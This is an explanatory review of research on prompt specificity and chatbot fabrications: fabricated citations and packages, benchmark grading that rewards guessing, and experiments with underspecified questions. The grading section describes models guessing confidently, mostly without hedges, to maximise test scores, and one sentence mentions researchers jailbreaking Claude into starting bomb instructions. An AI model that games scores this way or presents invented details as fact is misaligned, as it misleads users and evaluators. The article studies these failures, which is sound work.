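# Prompt specificity and fabricated answers from chatbots

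## What counts as a fabricated answer and what makes a prompt specific

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes present things that do not exist as fact, such as a journal article nobody wrote or a software function nobody programmed. Common advice for avoiding this is to write a more specific prompt. A prompt is the text a model receives, which consists of the user's message and any standing instructions from the service's operator, which developers call the system prompt. How well the advice works depends a good deal on what "specific" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

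The question "Does starting later help?" doesn't state its subject, so the model has to pick one. Rewriting it as "Does starting school later help teenagers sleep longer?" supplies the subject. Most people would also call "List five papers, with DOIs, on later starts at Icelandic boarding schools" specific, but the extra detail increases what the model has to supply without giving it anything to answer with. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is the permanent code that leads to a published article.) The prompt still asks for five papers even if the model learned of none in training.

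The same process produces both replies. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it uses patterns learned in training to compute how probable each possible next token is. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model generates a DOI the same way as any other text, and nothing in this process checks whether the DOI leads to a real document. Some chatbots can also search, which means the software fetches web pages or other documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Researchers call this retrieval. OpenAI explains in a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, that ChatGPT without search relies on what the model learned in training, and that its web tools are on by default. Whether the model could search therefore matters when interpreting almost any experiment on this subject.

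### Fabrication and ordinary error

A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact but that corresponds to nothing real, such as a citation to an article that nobody published or a quotation that a researcher never said. Errors about real things are not fabrications. Suppose a real trial found that pupils slept 34 minutes longer after their school moved its first lesson. A model that reports 43 minutes has misstated a real result, and one that cites the trial's article with the wrong year has got a detail of a real source wrong. A model that gives the school's old timetable is giving outdated information, which was true when the developer gathered the training data.

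A reader can correct a wrong year in a citation by finding the article, but not if the article was invented. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* separates these two problems in an experiment with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The researchers had the model write short literature reviews, looked up the references in online databases, and classified each as fabricated, real but with errors, or fully accurate.

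For computer code, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) treats an error as a fabrication if even a perfect debugger couldn't fix the program without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary condition is not a fabrication, because the algorithm is real and only the boundary needs correcting. A program that imports a module called torchtext.secure_tokenizers is one, because that module does not exist and debugging can't make the import work. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test, which is whether the code would run if its made-up functions or arguments existed. Its count is slightly broader because it also includes real functions that the model supplies with the wrong type of data.

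Developers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name. Anyone could later publish a package under a name that a model invented, so a count of fabricated packages is accurate only as of the day someone checked.

Researchers and developers usually call fabricated answers "hallucinations", or sometimes "confabulations", but they tend to use these terms for ordinary errors as well. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, applies the term to any text that is factually incorrect or inconsistent with the material supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) covers both incorrect facts and invented entities, though it lists them separately. OpenAI's help page puts wrong dates and references to non-existent sources in a single list. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore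 mostly measure ordinary errors, so it is a mistake to treat it as equivalent to a rate of invented references.

### Five things called specificity

The school example can become more specific in at least five ways.

- Detail that settles the question. "Does starting later help?" becomes "Does starting school later help teenagers sleep longer?" The short version is an underspecified question: it lacks information needed to fix one answer.
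- A narrow or rare topic. "What is known about school start times?" becomes "What is known about start times at Icelandic boarding schools?" Both questions are clear. The narrower one concerns a subject on which people have probably written much less.
- A demand for precise output. The user asks for a DOI, a version number or twenty references, where a general description would have left the model free to stay with what it can support.
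- The naming of a particular entity. "Summarise the Halvorsen trial of school start times" points to one study. If that trial exists, the name helps. If it doesn't, the prompt contains a false premise, meaning that it takes something untrue for granted.
- Instructions on conduct. "Use only real sources, and say so if you know of none" adds nothing about schools or sleep. It concerns how the model should behave when it lacks an answer.

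One prompt can be specific in several of these ways at once. The request for five papers with DOIs combines a narrow topic with a demand for precise output. If the chatbot fabricates papers in response, we can't tell from the answer alone which of the two was responsible.

Users leave out details that would settle their questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers who used a search-equipped research agent for two weeks, and compared their first queries with their final ones. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first lacked. The first query lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these pairs, and precise terminology in 37%. In 33% it lacked a preference, such as a comparison the user wanted or a format for the answer, which is closer to a demand on the output than a clarification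 of the subject. Some pairs fell into more than one category. The sample is small, but users seem to change several things together when they revise a query to be "more specific".

Research does not use the word "specificity" consistently either. *DETAIL Matters* (2025), a study of how prompts affect reasoning, treats it as a scale from vague to detailed, and creates its test prompts by making very detailed ones more general step by step. In the GPT-4o experiment on citations, "specificity" refers to the topic, which is either a general overview of a mental disorder or a review of digital treatments for it.

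Statistical evidence also suggests that these properties behave differently. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question, sorted the questions into three risk bands by how many answers were wrong, and estimated which features of the wording were associated with a higher band. They measured association with the odds ratio, where 1 means no association and 2 means doubled odds.

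| Feature of the question | Odds ratio for a higher risk band |
|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 |
| Excessive details | 1.28 |
| Named entities present | 1.009 |
| Specialised domain | 1.003 |

Vague questions were associated with many more wrong answers, and overloaded questions with a smaller increase. Neither a specialised field nor a named entity made a detectable difference in this regression. These findings are correlations, since Watson and colleagues did not rewrite the vague questions to see whether the answers improved. They also relied on a language model to label the features. The datasets consist largely of quiz and comprehension questions, so they are a poor guide to requests for twenty references. In particular, the odds ratio of almost exactly 1 for named entities is not evidence that prompts naming something non-existent are safe.

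### Counting answers, abstentions and errors

A model does not have to answer. Abstention means declining, replying "I don't know" or asking for the missing information. For an underspecified question, asking is often the best reply available. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining, and selective risk is the share of those attempted answers that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong answers per question asked:

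wrong answers per question = coverage × selective risk

An invented example shows why one number is not enough. A user asks a model 100 questions in terse wording, then asks the same 100 in fuller wording.

| | Terse wording | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 10 |
| Attempted answers | 40 | 90 |
| Right answers | 24 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 27 |
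| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 30% |

Selective risk falls from 40% to 30%, so any given answer deserves more trust. Yet the user gets 27 wrong answers instead of 16, because the model attempts far more questions. The fuller wording brings 39 more right answers and 11 more wrong ones, so it is better unless a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. That makes it an easy choice for pub-quiz practice, but probably the worse one for references in a court filing.

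Real data can show the same pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose developers let anyone download them), once in full and once with the subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Including the subject lowered selective risk from 52.0% to 39.1% and raised coverage from 66.3% to 98.3%. Right answers per question asked nearly doubled, from 31.8% to 59.9%, but wrong answers also rose slightly, from 34.5% to 38.5%. Looking only at wrong answers per question would therefore give the misleading impression that removing the subject did no harm.

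Selective risk in such an experiment also includes errors that aren't fabrications. A model that names the wrong tribe has usually named a real one, so its answer is a mistake but not a fabrication under the definition above. Fabrication rates come from experiments where researchers check whether the article, case or package exists.

Abstentions also need to be carefully distinguished from answers. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels that both assigned, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, including 238 replies to questions without a subject. Without that correction, the study would have greatly overstated how often the reduced questions led to wrong answers.

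Hedging differs from abstention because the model still gives an answer, but signals doubt with wording such as "I think" or "might". Sadi and colleagues coded wording as hedged, qualified ("likely", "generally", or any plain statement), or assertive ("definitely"). A hedge may warn readers, but they can still copy the answer. Dasu and colleagues use "hedged compliance" for replies in which a model notes that a package may not exist and then writes code that uses it, and they count those replies as hallucinations. That seems right for code, since a hurried developer is likely to take the code and skip the remark.

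### What developers advise

Current guides from model developers recommend specificity in general terms. The first recommendation in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering best practices for ChatGPT* is to be clear and specific, avoiding ambiguity and being as precise as possible to get accurate and relevant responses. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) cautions that too much extra information can make an answer less helpful. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering best practices* (November 2025) goes further: "The more specific you are about what you want, the better the results."

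"Better results" covers much more than the absence of fabrication, so Anthropic's list of what makes a prompt specific is broad. It includes context about the audience and the goal, but also word counts, formats and technical constraints. In the guide's example of a specific prompt, the user asks for a Mediterranean meal plan for a person with pre-diabetes, at 1,800 calories a day, "with complete nutritional breakdowns". The medical purpose and the calorie limit clarify what the user wants. The request for breakdowns demands precise output, dozens of figures that the model may or may not be able to support. The guide recommends both kinds of detail without distinguishing between them.

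For hallucination, Anthropic instead recommends in that guide that users give the model explicit permission to express uncertainty. This tells the model how to behave, and experiments are needed to show how well such instructions work. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) links specificity to fabrication more directly. It recommends prompt engineering, the deliberate design of prompts, to counter hallucinations caused by vague or ambiguous inputs. This narrow advice is plausible, but it doesn't address what happens when the input is clear and the model doesn't know the answer. *Minimizing hallucinations*, an earlier page of Anthropic's documentation, lists that case and ambiguity as separate situations in which models hallucinate.

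## Why a model fills in a detail it does not know

A model may have no means of answering a question, even a perfectly clear one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month in a set format, and only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots working without web search also each gave a different title and year for his doctoral dissertation, and every title and year was wrong.

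The birthday prompt failed even though it follows the usual advice by naming the person, fixing the format and allowing the model not to answer. Kalai and colleagues trace such failures to two causes. The first stage of training produces plausible errors, and researchers then grade models in a way that discourages answers such as "I don't know". Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

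### Errors from the first stage of training

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust this base model to behave like an assistant, which includes training it to fabricate less.

Some fabrications come from false statements in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would go wrong even if every training document were true. Their proof connects writing valid text to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid:

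1. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into valid ones and errors. For one person's birthday there are 365 plausible dates, of which 1 is valid and 364 are errors.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error".
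4. Compare how often these verdicts are wrong with how often the model writes errors itself.

The two rates obey an inequality:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because rescaling the probabilities to close it would improve the model's predictions.

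The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgement. An error that the judge accepts as valid is at least twice as likely in the model's writing as in the test, where errors make up only half the items. When the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given it too little probability. Calibration then requires the missing probability to go to other low-rated texts, nearly all of which are errors.

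Suppose the training text never mentions the person's birthday, so the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. When the model acts as a judge, it therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. There is no miscalibration, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model picking dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

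Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell a well-spelled sentence from a badly spelled one. Its error rate in judging spelling is therefore low, and the inequality allows it to write correctly. It can't learn to judge birthdays this way, because no pattern connects a person to a birthday. According to Kalai and colleagues, adding many "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't remove the problem.

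The proof applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions with stored answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated in the sense above, since its output would look nothing like its training text, but a user wouldn't mind. Post-training could in principle move a chatbot in the same direction.

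### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many facts of a given kind a base model will lack, Kalai and colleagues use the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Facts that appear only once in a training text can help estimate how many facts the text lacks. This reasoning builds on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed, and it does not assume that models can't retain a fact after a single appearance. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. A list with many species seen only once suggests that many others are unrecorded. In the same way, a training text with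 many birthdays that appear only once has probably missed many others. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

The result helps explain why a narrower topic can be riskier. When a user narrows the topic from school start times to start times at Icelandic boarding schools, they move from facts that many documents repeat towards facts that appear once or not at all.

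References fit the theory less well. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers publicise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, and that other articles cite it, so relatively few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, and group this with other cases where a model is poorly suited to its task, such as counting letters when it processes tokens. That may well be right, but it doesn't predict how often a model will invent a reference. The premise that relatively few references appear only once also probably holds better for famous papers than for obscure ones, and better for titles than for page numbers and DOIs, which people repeat less often.

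The seen-once result also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, examines the Kalai and Vempala framework that the result came from. In that framework, a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text and add prompts and abstentions, so their version is closer to ordinary use. Even so, the 20% figure is a better guide to which subjects are risky than a forecast for any particular chatbot.

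### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

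These scores influence which training data, methods and models developers choose. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let p be the model's chance of being right and L the number of points it loses if it is wrong:

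expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining only if p > (1 − p) × L. Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t. The condition becomes p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t.

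At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. The version in Nature has 3.) The same model should behave differently under other penalties:

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Better choice |
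|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question, so that a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary scoring discourages a fix for hallucination. A model wrote two independent answers to a SimpleQA question and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

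| Model | Right, without fix | Right, with fix | Wrong, without fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

With the fix, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, which most users would consider a good trade. But all four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. When each wrong answer lost a point, all four scored higher with the fix.

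### Objections to the incentive account

The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scoring penalises caution, but much weaker evidence that such scoring is why chatbots guess. Testing that explanation would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they fabricate answers, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

Behavioural studies don't settle why models guess either. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested guessed on about two thirds of the questions with a missing subject. They note that this pattern is what one would expect from accuracy-only grading, but that their study can't show why the models behave as they do. On the remaining third, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer, which a model that only maximised its score would never do. Other pressures must therefore affect them too, presumably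 including deliberate training to abstain. The incentive account alone doesn't show how strong each pressure is.

A penalty also deters a model only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that small models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one, so "guessing when unsure" does not describe these errors well.

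Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including one that is important for prompt wording. Their theory defines errors using only the prompt and the response, so if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, that doesn't count as an error. The theory therefore covers clear questions that the model can't answer, but not ambiguous ones. All errors also count equally in the theory, whether the model gets a page number wrong or invents an article. Finally, users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that state one are less like real use.

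The scoring argument is mathematically sound, and grading plausibly makes fabrication harder to remove. No one knows how much of the fabrication in current chatbots is due to grading.

### When a model recognises a name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. The researchers identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. One group of features is active unless something suppresses it, and it leads the model to reply that it has too little information.

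When a question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features associated with known entities become active and suppress the model's default of declining, so it answers. When the question is about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model, the default stays in place and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, or inhibited the ones for unknown names, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

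In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues reported internal signals that track whether a model recognises an entity.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. Anthropic found that the known-entity features can become active when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The model's default refusal to answer then switches off when it should have stayed on, and the model makes up a plausible answer. In Anthropic's example, the model credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a paper that other people wrote. That paper was real, but the same error could just as easily produce an invented title.

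If this mechanism is general, adding a famous name to a prompt could make fabrication more likely. A request for a paper by a prominent scientist on a subject she never studied would switch off the default refusal without giving the model anything to answer with, whereas the same request with an unfamiliar name might get a refusal. This is an extrapolation from work on one model, which newer ones have since replaced. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts. The examples concern people, and the model may handle journals and software packages differently.

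### Why precise output is harder

A more precise question has more possible wrong answers but still only one right answer. A model with no information about Kalai's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right date, but about a 1 in 4 chance of naming the right season, autumn. The inequality for base models reflects the same difference. With four seasons, there are three errors for the one valid answer, so the minimum error rate for a model with no information is 67%, compared with 99.7% for the exact date.

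A reference contains several precise details in a row. In almost any bibliography, a volume number follows the authors, year, title and journal, and very few entries say instead that the writer doesn't know the volume. Once a model has written those first details, "I don't know" is therefore a very unlikely continuation, even if it might be a likely reply at the start of an answer.

Anthropic observed a similar pressure when researchers tricked Claude into starting to give instructions for making a bomb. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going, and it refused only after it had completed a sentence. The experiment did not test references, but a half-written reference seems likely to create the same kind of pressure to continue.

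Each extra field also adds another chance of error. Suppose a reference has six fields (authors, title, journal, year, volume and DOI), each is right 90% of the time, and errors in one field are independent of errors in the others. The chance that all six are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or 53%. The chance falls quickly as fields become less reliable or the user asks for more references:

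| Each field right | One field | One reference (6 fields) | Five references (30 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 74% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 53% | 4% |

The independence assumption is certainly false for references. If it held, all six fields would be wrong in only about one in a million references, and wholly invented papers would be almost unheard of. Errors cluster because a model that has learned a paper well tends to get most of its fields right, while no field can be right if the paper doesn't exist. One error can also cause others, since each field depends on the text before it. Simhi and colleagues describe earlier research on this "snowballing", in which a first mistake leads a model to produce increasingly elaborate false explanations. A wrong author at the start of a reference makes a title typical of that author more probable, and then a journal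 that would suit the title.

The 53% figure depends on how errors cluster. If each field is right 90% of the time, the share of entirely correct references can be anywhere from 40%, when no reference contains more than one error, to 90%, when the model reproduces most references perfectly and invents every field in the rest.

Scattered errors mostly give real papers the wrong volume or year, while clustered errors produce citations to papers that don't exist. A single average across fields doesn't show this difference.

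## Questions that leave out information compared with complete questions

The advice to be specific is best supported for questions that leave out something the user knows, such as which person, year or product the question is about. Sadi and colleagues tested this most directly, by comparing each question with a shortened version of itself. A hard question is hard in both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

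### The same question with and without its subject

Sadi and colleagues took 78 general-knowledge questions and 64 specialist ones from existing tests, and used the same answer key for the complete and incomplete versions of each question. All five models received a standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" and ran at temperature zero, where the software picks the most probable token at each step. The models gave 710 replies to complete questions and 710 to incomplete ones.

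The researchers published their hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis plan before scoring any reply, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They list their departures from the plan. For example, each of the two raters scored about half of the replies instead of all of them. The most important departure came after scoring, when the researchers relabelled 247 replies as abstentions with help from an AI assistant. Under the old labels, the error rate for incomplete questions would have been up to 68%. The researchers released the original labels, so others can check each decision.

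After relabelling, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of incomplete questions, and their selective risk (the share of the answers they gave that were wrong) was 52.0% on incomplete questions and 39.1% on complete ones. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. In 97 of these, it was right only on the complete version, and in 20 it was right only on the incomplete version.

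| Model | Asked or declined, incomplete questions | Selective risk, complete | Selective risk, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

The models asked for clarification at similar rates, but leaving out the subject hurt some much more than others. For Nemotron 3 Super, the difference between incomplete and complete questions was under 3 percentage points.

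Fourteen questions were faulty even in their complete form because they referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see. With those questions excluded, selective risk rises from 34.1% to 48.8% when the subject is missing, a slightly larger increase than in the full set.

One of the preregistered comparisons gives a much bigger gap, with error rates of 28.9% on complete general questions and 67.2% on incomplete specialist ones. These questions differ in topic as well as detail, so detail alone doesn't explain the gap. Specialist questions had a higher error rate in every model, and supplying the subject did not noticeably narrow the gap between specialist and general questions. Many of the specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out common misconceptions, so they don't just test knowledge of rare facts.

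### Where the wrong answers come from

Complete questions still led to slightly more wrong answers per question asked (38.5% against 34.5%). The published totals make it possible to work out roughly where the wrong answers arose:

| What the model did with the incomplete question | Cases | Wrong answers, incomplete version | Wrong answers, complete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 471 | 245 | about 167 |
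| Asked or declined | 239 | 0 | about 106 |
| Total | 710 | 245 | 273 |

Adding the missing subject to the question removed nearly a third of the wrong answers in cases where the models had been guessing. In cases where they had asked for clarification or declined to answer, adding the subject led them to answer almost every time, and about 46% of those answers were wrong. Overall, the number of wrong answers rose.

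However, a conversation usually continues after the model asks for clarification. If the user supplies the missing subject each time, and the model then answers as it answered the complete question, incomplete questions lead to about 351 wrong answers (245 + 106), or 49% of the 710 cases, compared with 38.5% for complete questions. By this count, detail does reduce wrong answers. The 34.5% figure for incomplete questions is lower because it excludes errors made after the user clarifies. A user who gives up when asked for clarification, or looks the answer up elsewhere, does avoid those extra errors.

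The models got well over a third of the complete questions wrong. Those questions already included the subject, so adding it can't fix these errors.

### Wording that doesn't reveal a guess

Users could cope with guesses if the model flagged them, but Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

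Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those without one. A hedge is therefore a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is not much reason to trust it. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one has the more doubtful wording only about 56% of the time (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%.

When a question leaves out its subject, the most useful warning would be a statement of the assumed subject, such as "I take this to be about Geronimo", because the user would see a mismatch at once. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumed subject or noted that context was missing. The researchers found these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed a few.

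All the questions were in English, and none of the models was proprietary. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged clarifying questions and caveats. The exact rates probably don't apply to the chatbots most people use, although other researchers have found that newer proprietary models also often fail to ask clarifying questions.

### Vague questions in large datasets

Watson and colleagues cover far more questions than Sadi and colleagues, but they used existing questions as they were. Their risk bands depend on GPT-4o's answers to six paraphrases of each question. GPT-4o may have memorised well-known test questions, and rewording makes memorisation less useful. They decide whether each answer is wrong using a score that combines the verdict of a language model acting as judge (weight 0.6) with two measures of how closely the wording matches the answer key (weights 0.3 and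 0.1). The cut-off is 0.5, so in practice the judge's verdict settles every case. They class a question as safe if none of the six answers is wrong, borderline if one to three are, and risky if four to six are.

Of the 17 labelled linguistic features, lack of specificity had the largest odds ratio (2.38). The most protective feature was "answerability", with an odds ratio of 0.33.

The researchers label "Tell me about Tesla" as lacking specificity, and give as a specific alternative a request to summarise Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 in five bullets. The second request makes clear which Tesla and which period the user means, but it also sets a format, so the label mixes different kinds of specificity. "Excessive details" (odds ratio 1.28) means irrelevant ones, as when a user mentions a blue notebook from a trip to Italy before asking for a definition of mitosis, so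 that figure doesn't measure the effect of demanding a DOI.

Advising users to ask answerable questions is even less useful. A question counts as answerable if it has a verifiable answer, and adding detail to "Will Stock X crash next month?" would not give it one.

Vague questions may also be harder than specific ones for reasons other than their vagueness. Watson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by reweighting the data so that vague and specific questions were similar in their other labelled features, dataset and format. After this adjustment, vague questions were still about 21 percentage points more likely to be risky, and a separate matching method gave 20 points. This is considerably better evidence than the raw correlation, but the adjustment can only use features the researchers labelled, and they did not label how obscure the underlying fact was.

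A vague question may also have several defensible answers, but the answer key usually covers only one reading. Some of the extra "hallucinations" on vague questions are therefore probably reasonable answers to a reading the test's writers didn't have in mind.

The effect of length depended on the type of question. When the model received a passage containing the answer, 8% of questions were risky, and longer questions were no worse. For open-ended questions without a passage, 44.5% were risky, and the risk rose with length. Multiple-choice questions fell in between. Yet in the regression on all the data, longer questions were associated with lower risk (odds ratio 0.81). This is probably because length, as the researchers describe it, includes any passage supplied with the question, so the longest inputs tend to contain the answer. The association therefore doesn't show that users should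 write longer prompts. The gap between vague and specific questions was largest for short, open-ended ones, where adding a year or a name takes little effort.

### Rewriting the vague questions

Rewriting vague questions is a more direct test of whether detail helps. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, did this for questions from four popular test sets. They used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to flag underspecified questions. It flagged 15.9% of questions in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions, and the other model answered them.

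The scores below measure how far the words in an answer overlap with those in the answer key, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Test set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
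| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose in every case except Gemini on TriviaQA, where quiz writers had already supplied most of the necessary information. When a language model judged the answers instead, Gemini's TriviaQA score also rose slightly, from 84.3% to 87.6%.

These gains are an upper bound, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting model could see the correct answer. The researchers told it to write a question to which that answer would be beyond dispute, which a real user who doesn't know the answer can't do. They checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out the most obvious kind of leak. But a rewrite can give away a lot without using any word of the answer. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811.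 A rewrite that named the disease would remove most of the work.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 71% of one set of questions and 77% of another, so some of the questions it labeled underspecified were probably just difficult.

Huang and colleagues' examples suggest that many of the original errors weren't fabrications. One question asks who wrote "The Wedding March" (or "Here Comes The Bride"). Those titles usually refer to two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini's answer, Wagner, counted as an error. A clearer question would have prevented the mismatch, but the model hadn't invented anything.

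*DETAIL Matters* found that more detailed prompts improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% with vague prompts to 83% with detailed ones, and the smaller o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. Accuracy rose by 47 points on mathematical problems but only 2 on decision-making scenarios. These figures are rough because the experiment used just 30 tasks, six of each kind. Nobody checked the machine-written prompts by hand, so some vague versions may have lost information that the task needed. More importantly, the experiment measured whether the models reasoned correctly, not whether they invented sources or facts.

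### When the model can search

Vague questions cause different problems when a system can search. Wen and colleagues took questions from three research benchmarks and removed details of scope, replaced technical terms with generic ones, or removed the user's preferences. Three research agents (systems that search repeatedly and then write a report) answered both the complete and reduced versions.

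When details were missing from a question, the agents mostly wrote properly sourced answers to a different question from the one the user had in mind. Removing scope or technical terms made the reports fit the original question significantly worse in most comparisons, while removing preferences usually mattered less. For two of the agents, the researchers also checked whether the cited documents supported the reports' claims. Removing all the applicable details changed the share of citations that supported the claims by +0.5 percentage points for one agent and −2.1 for the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

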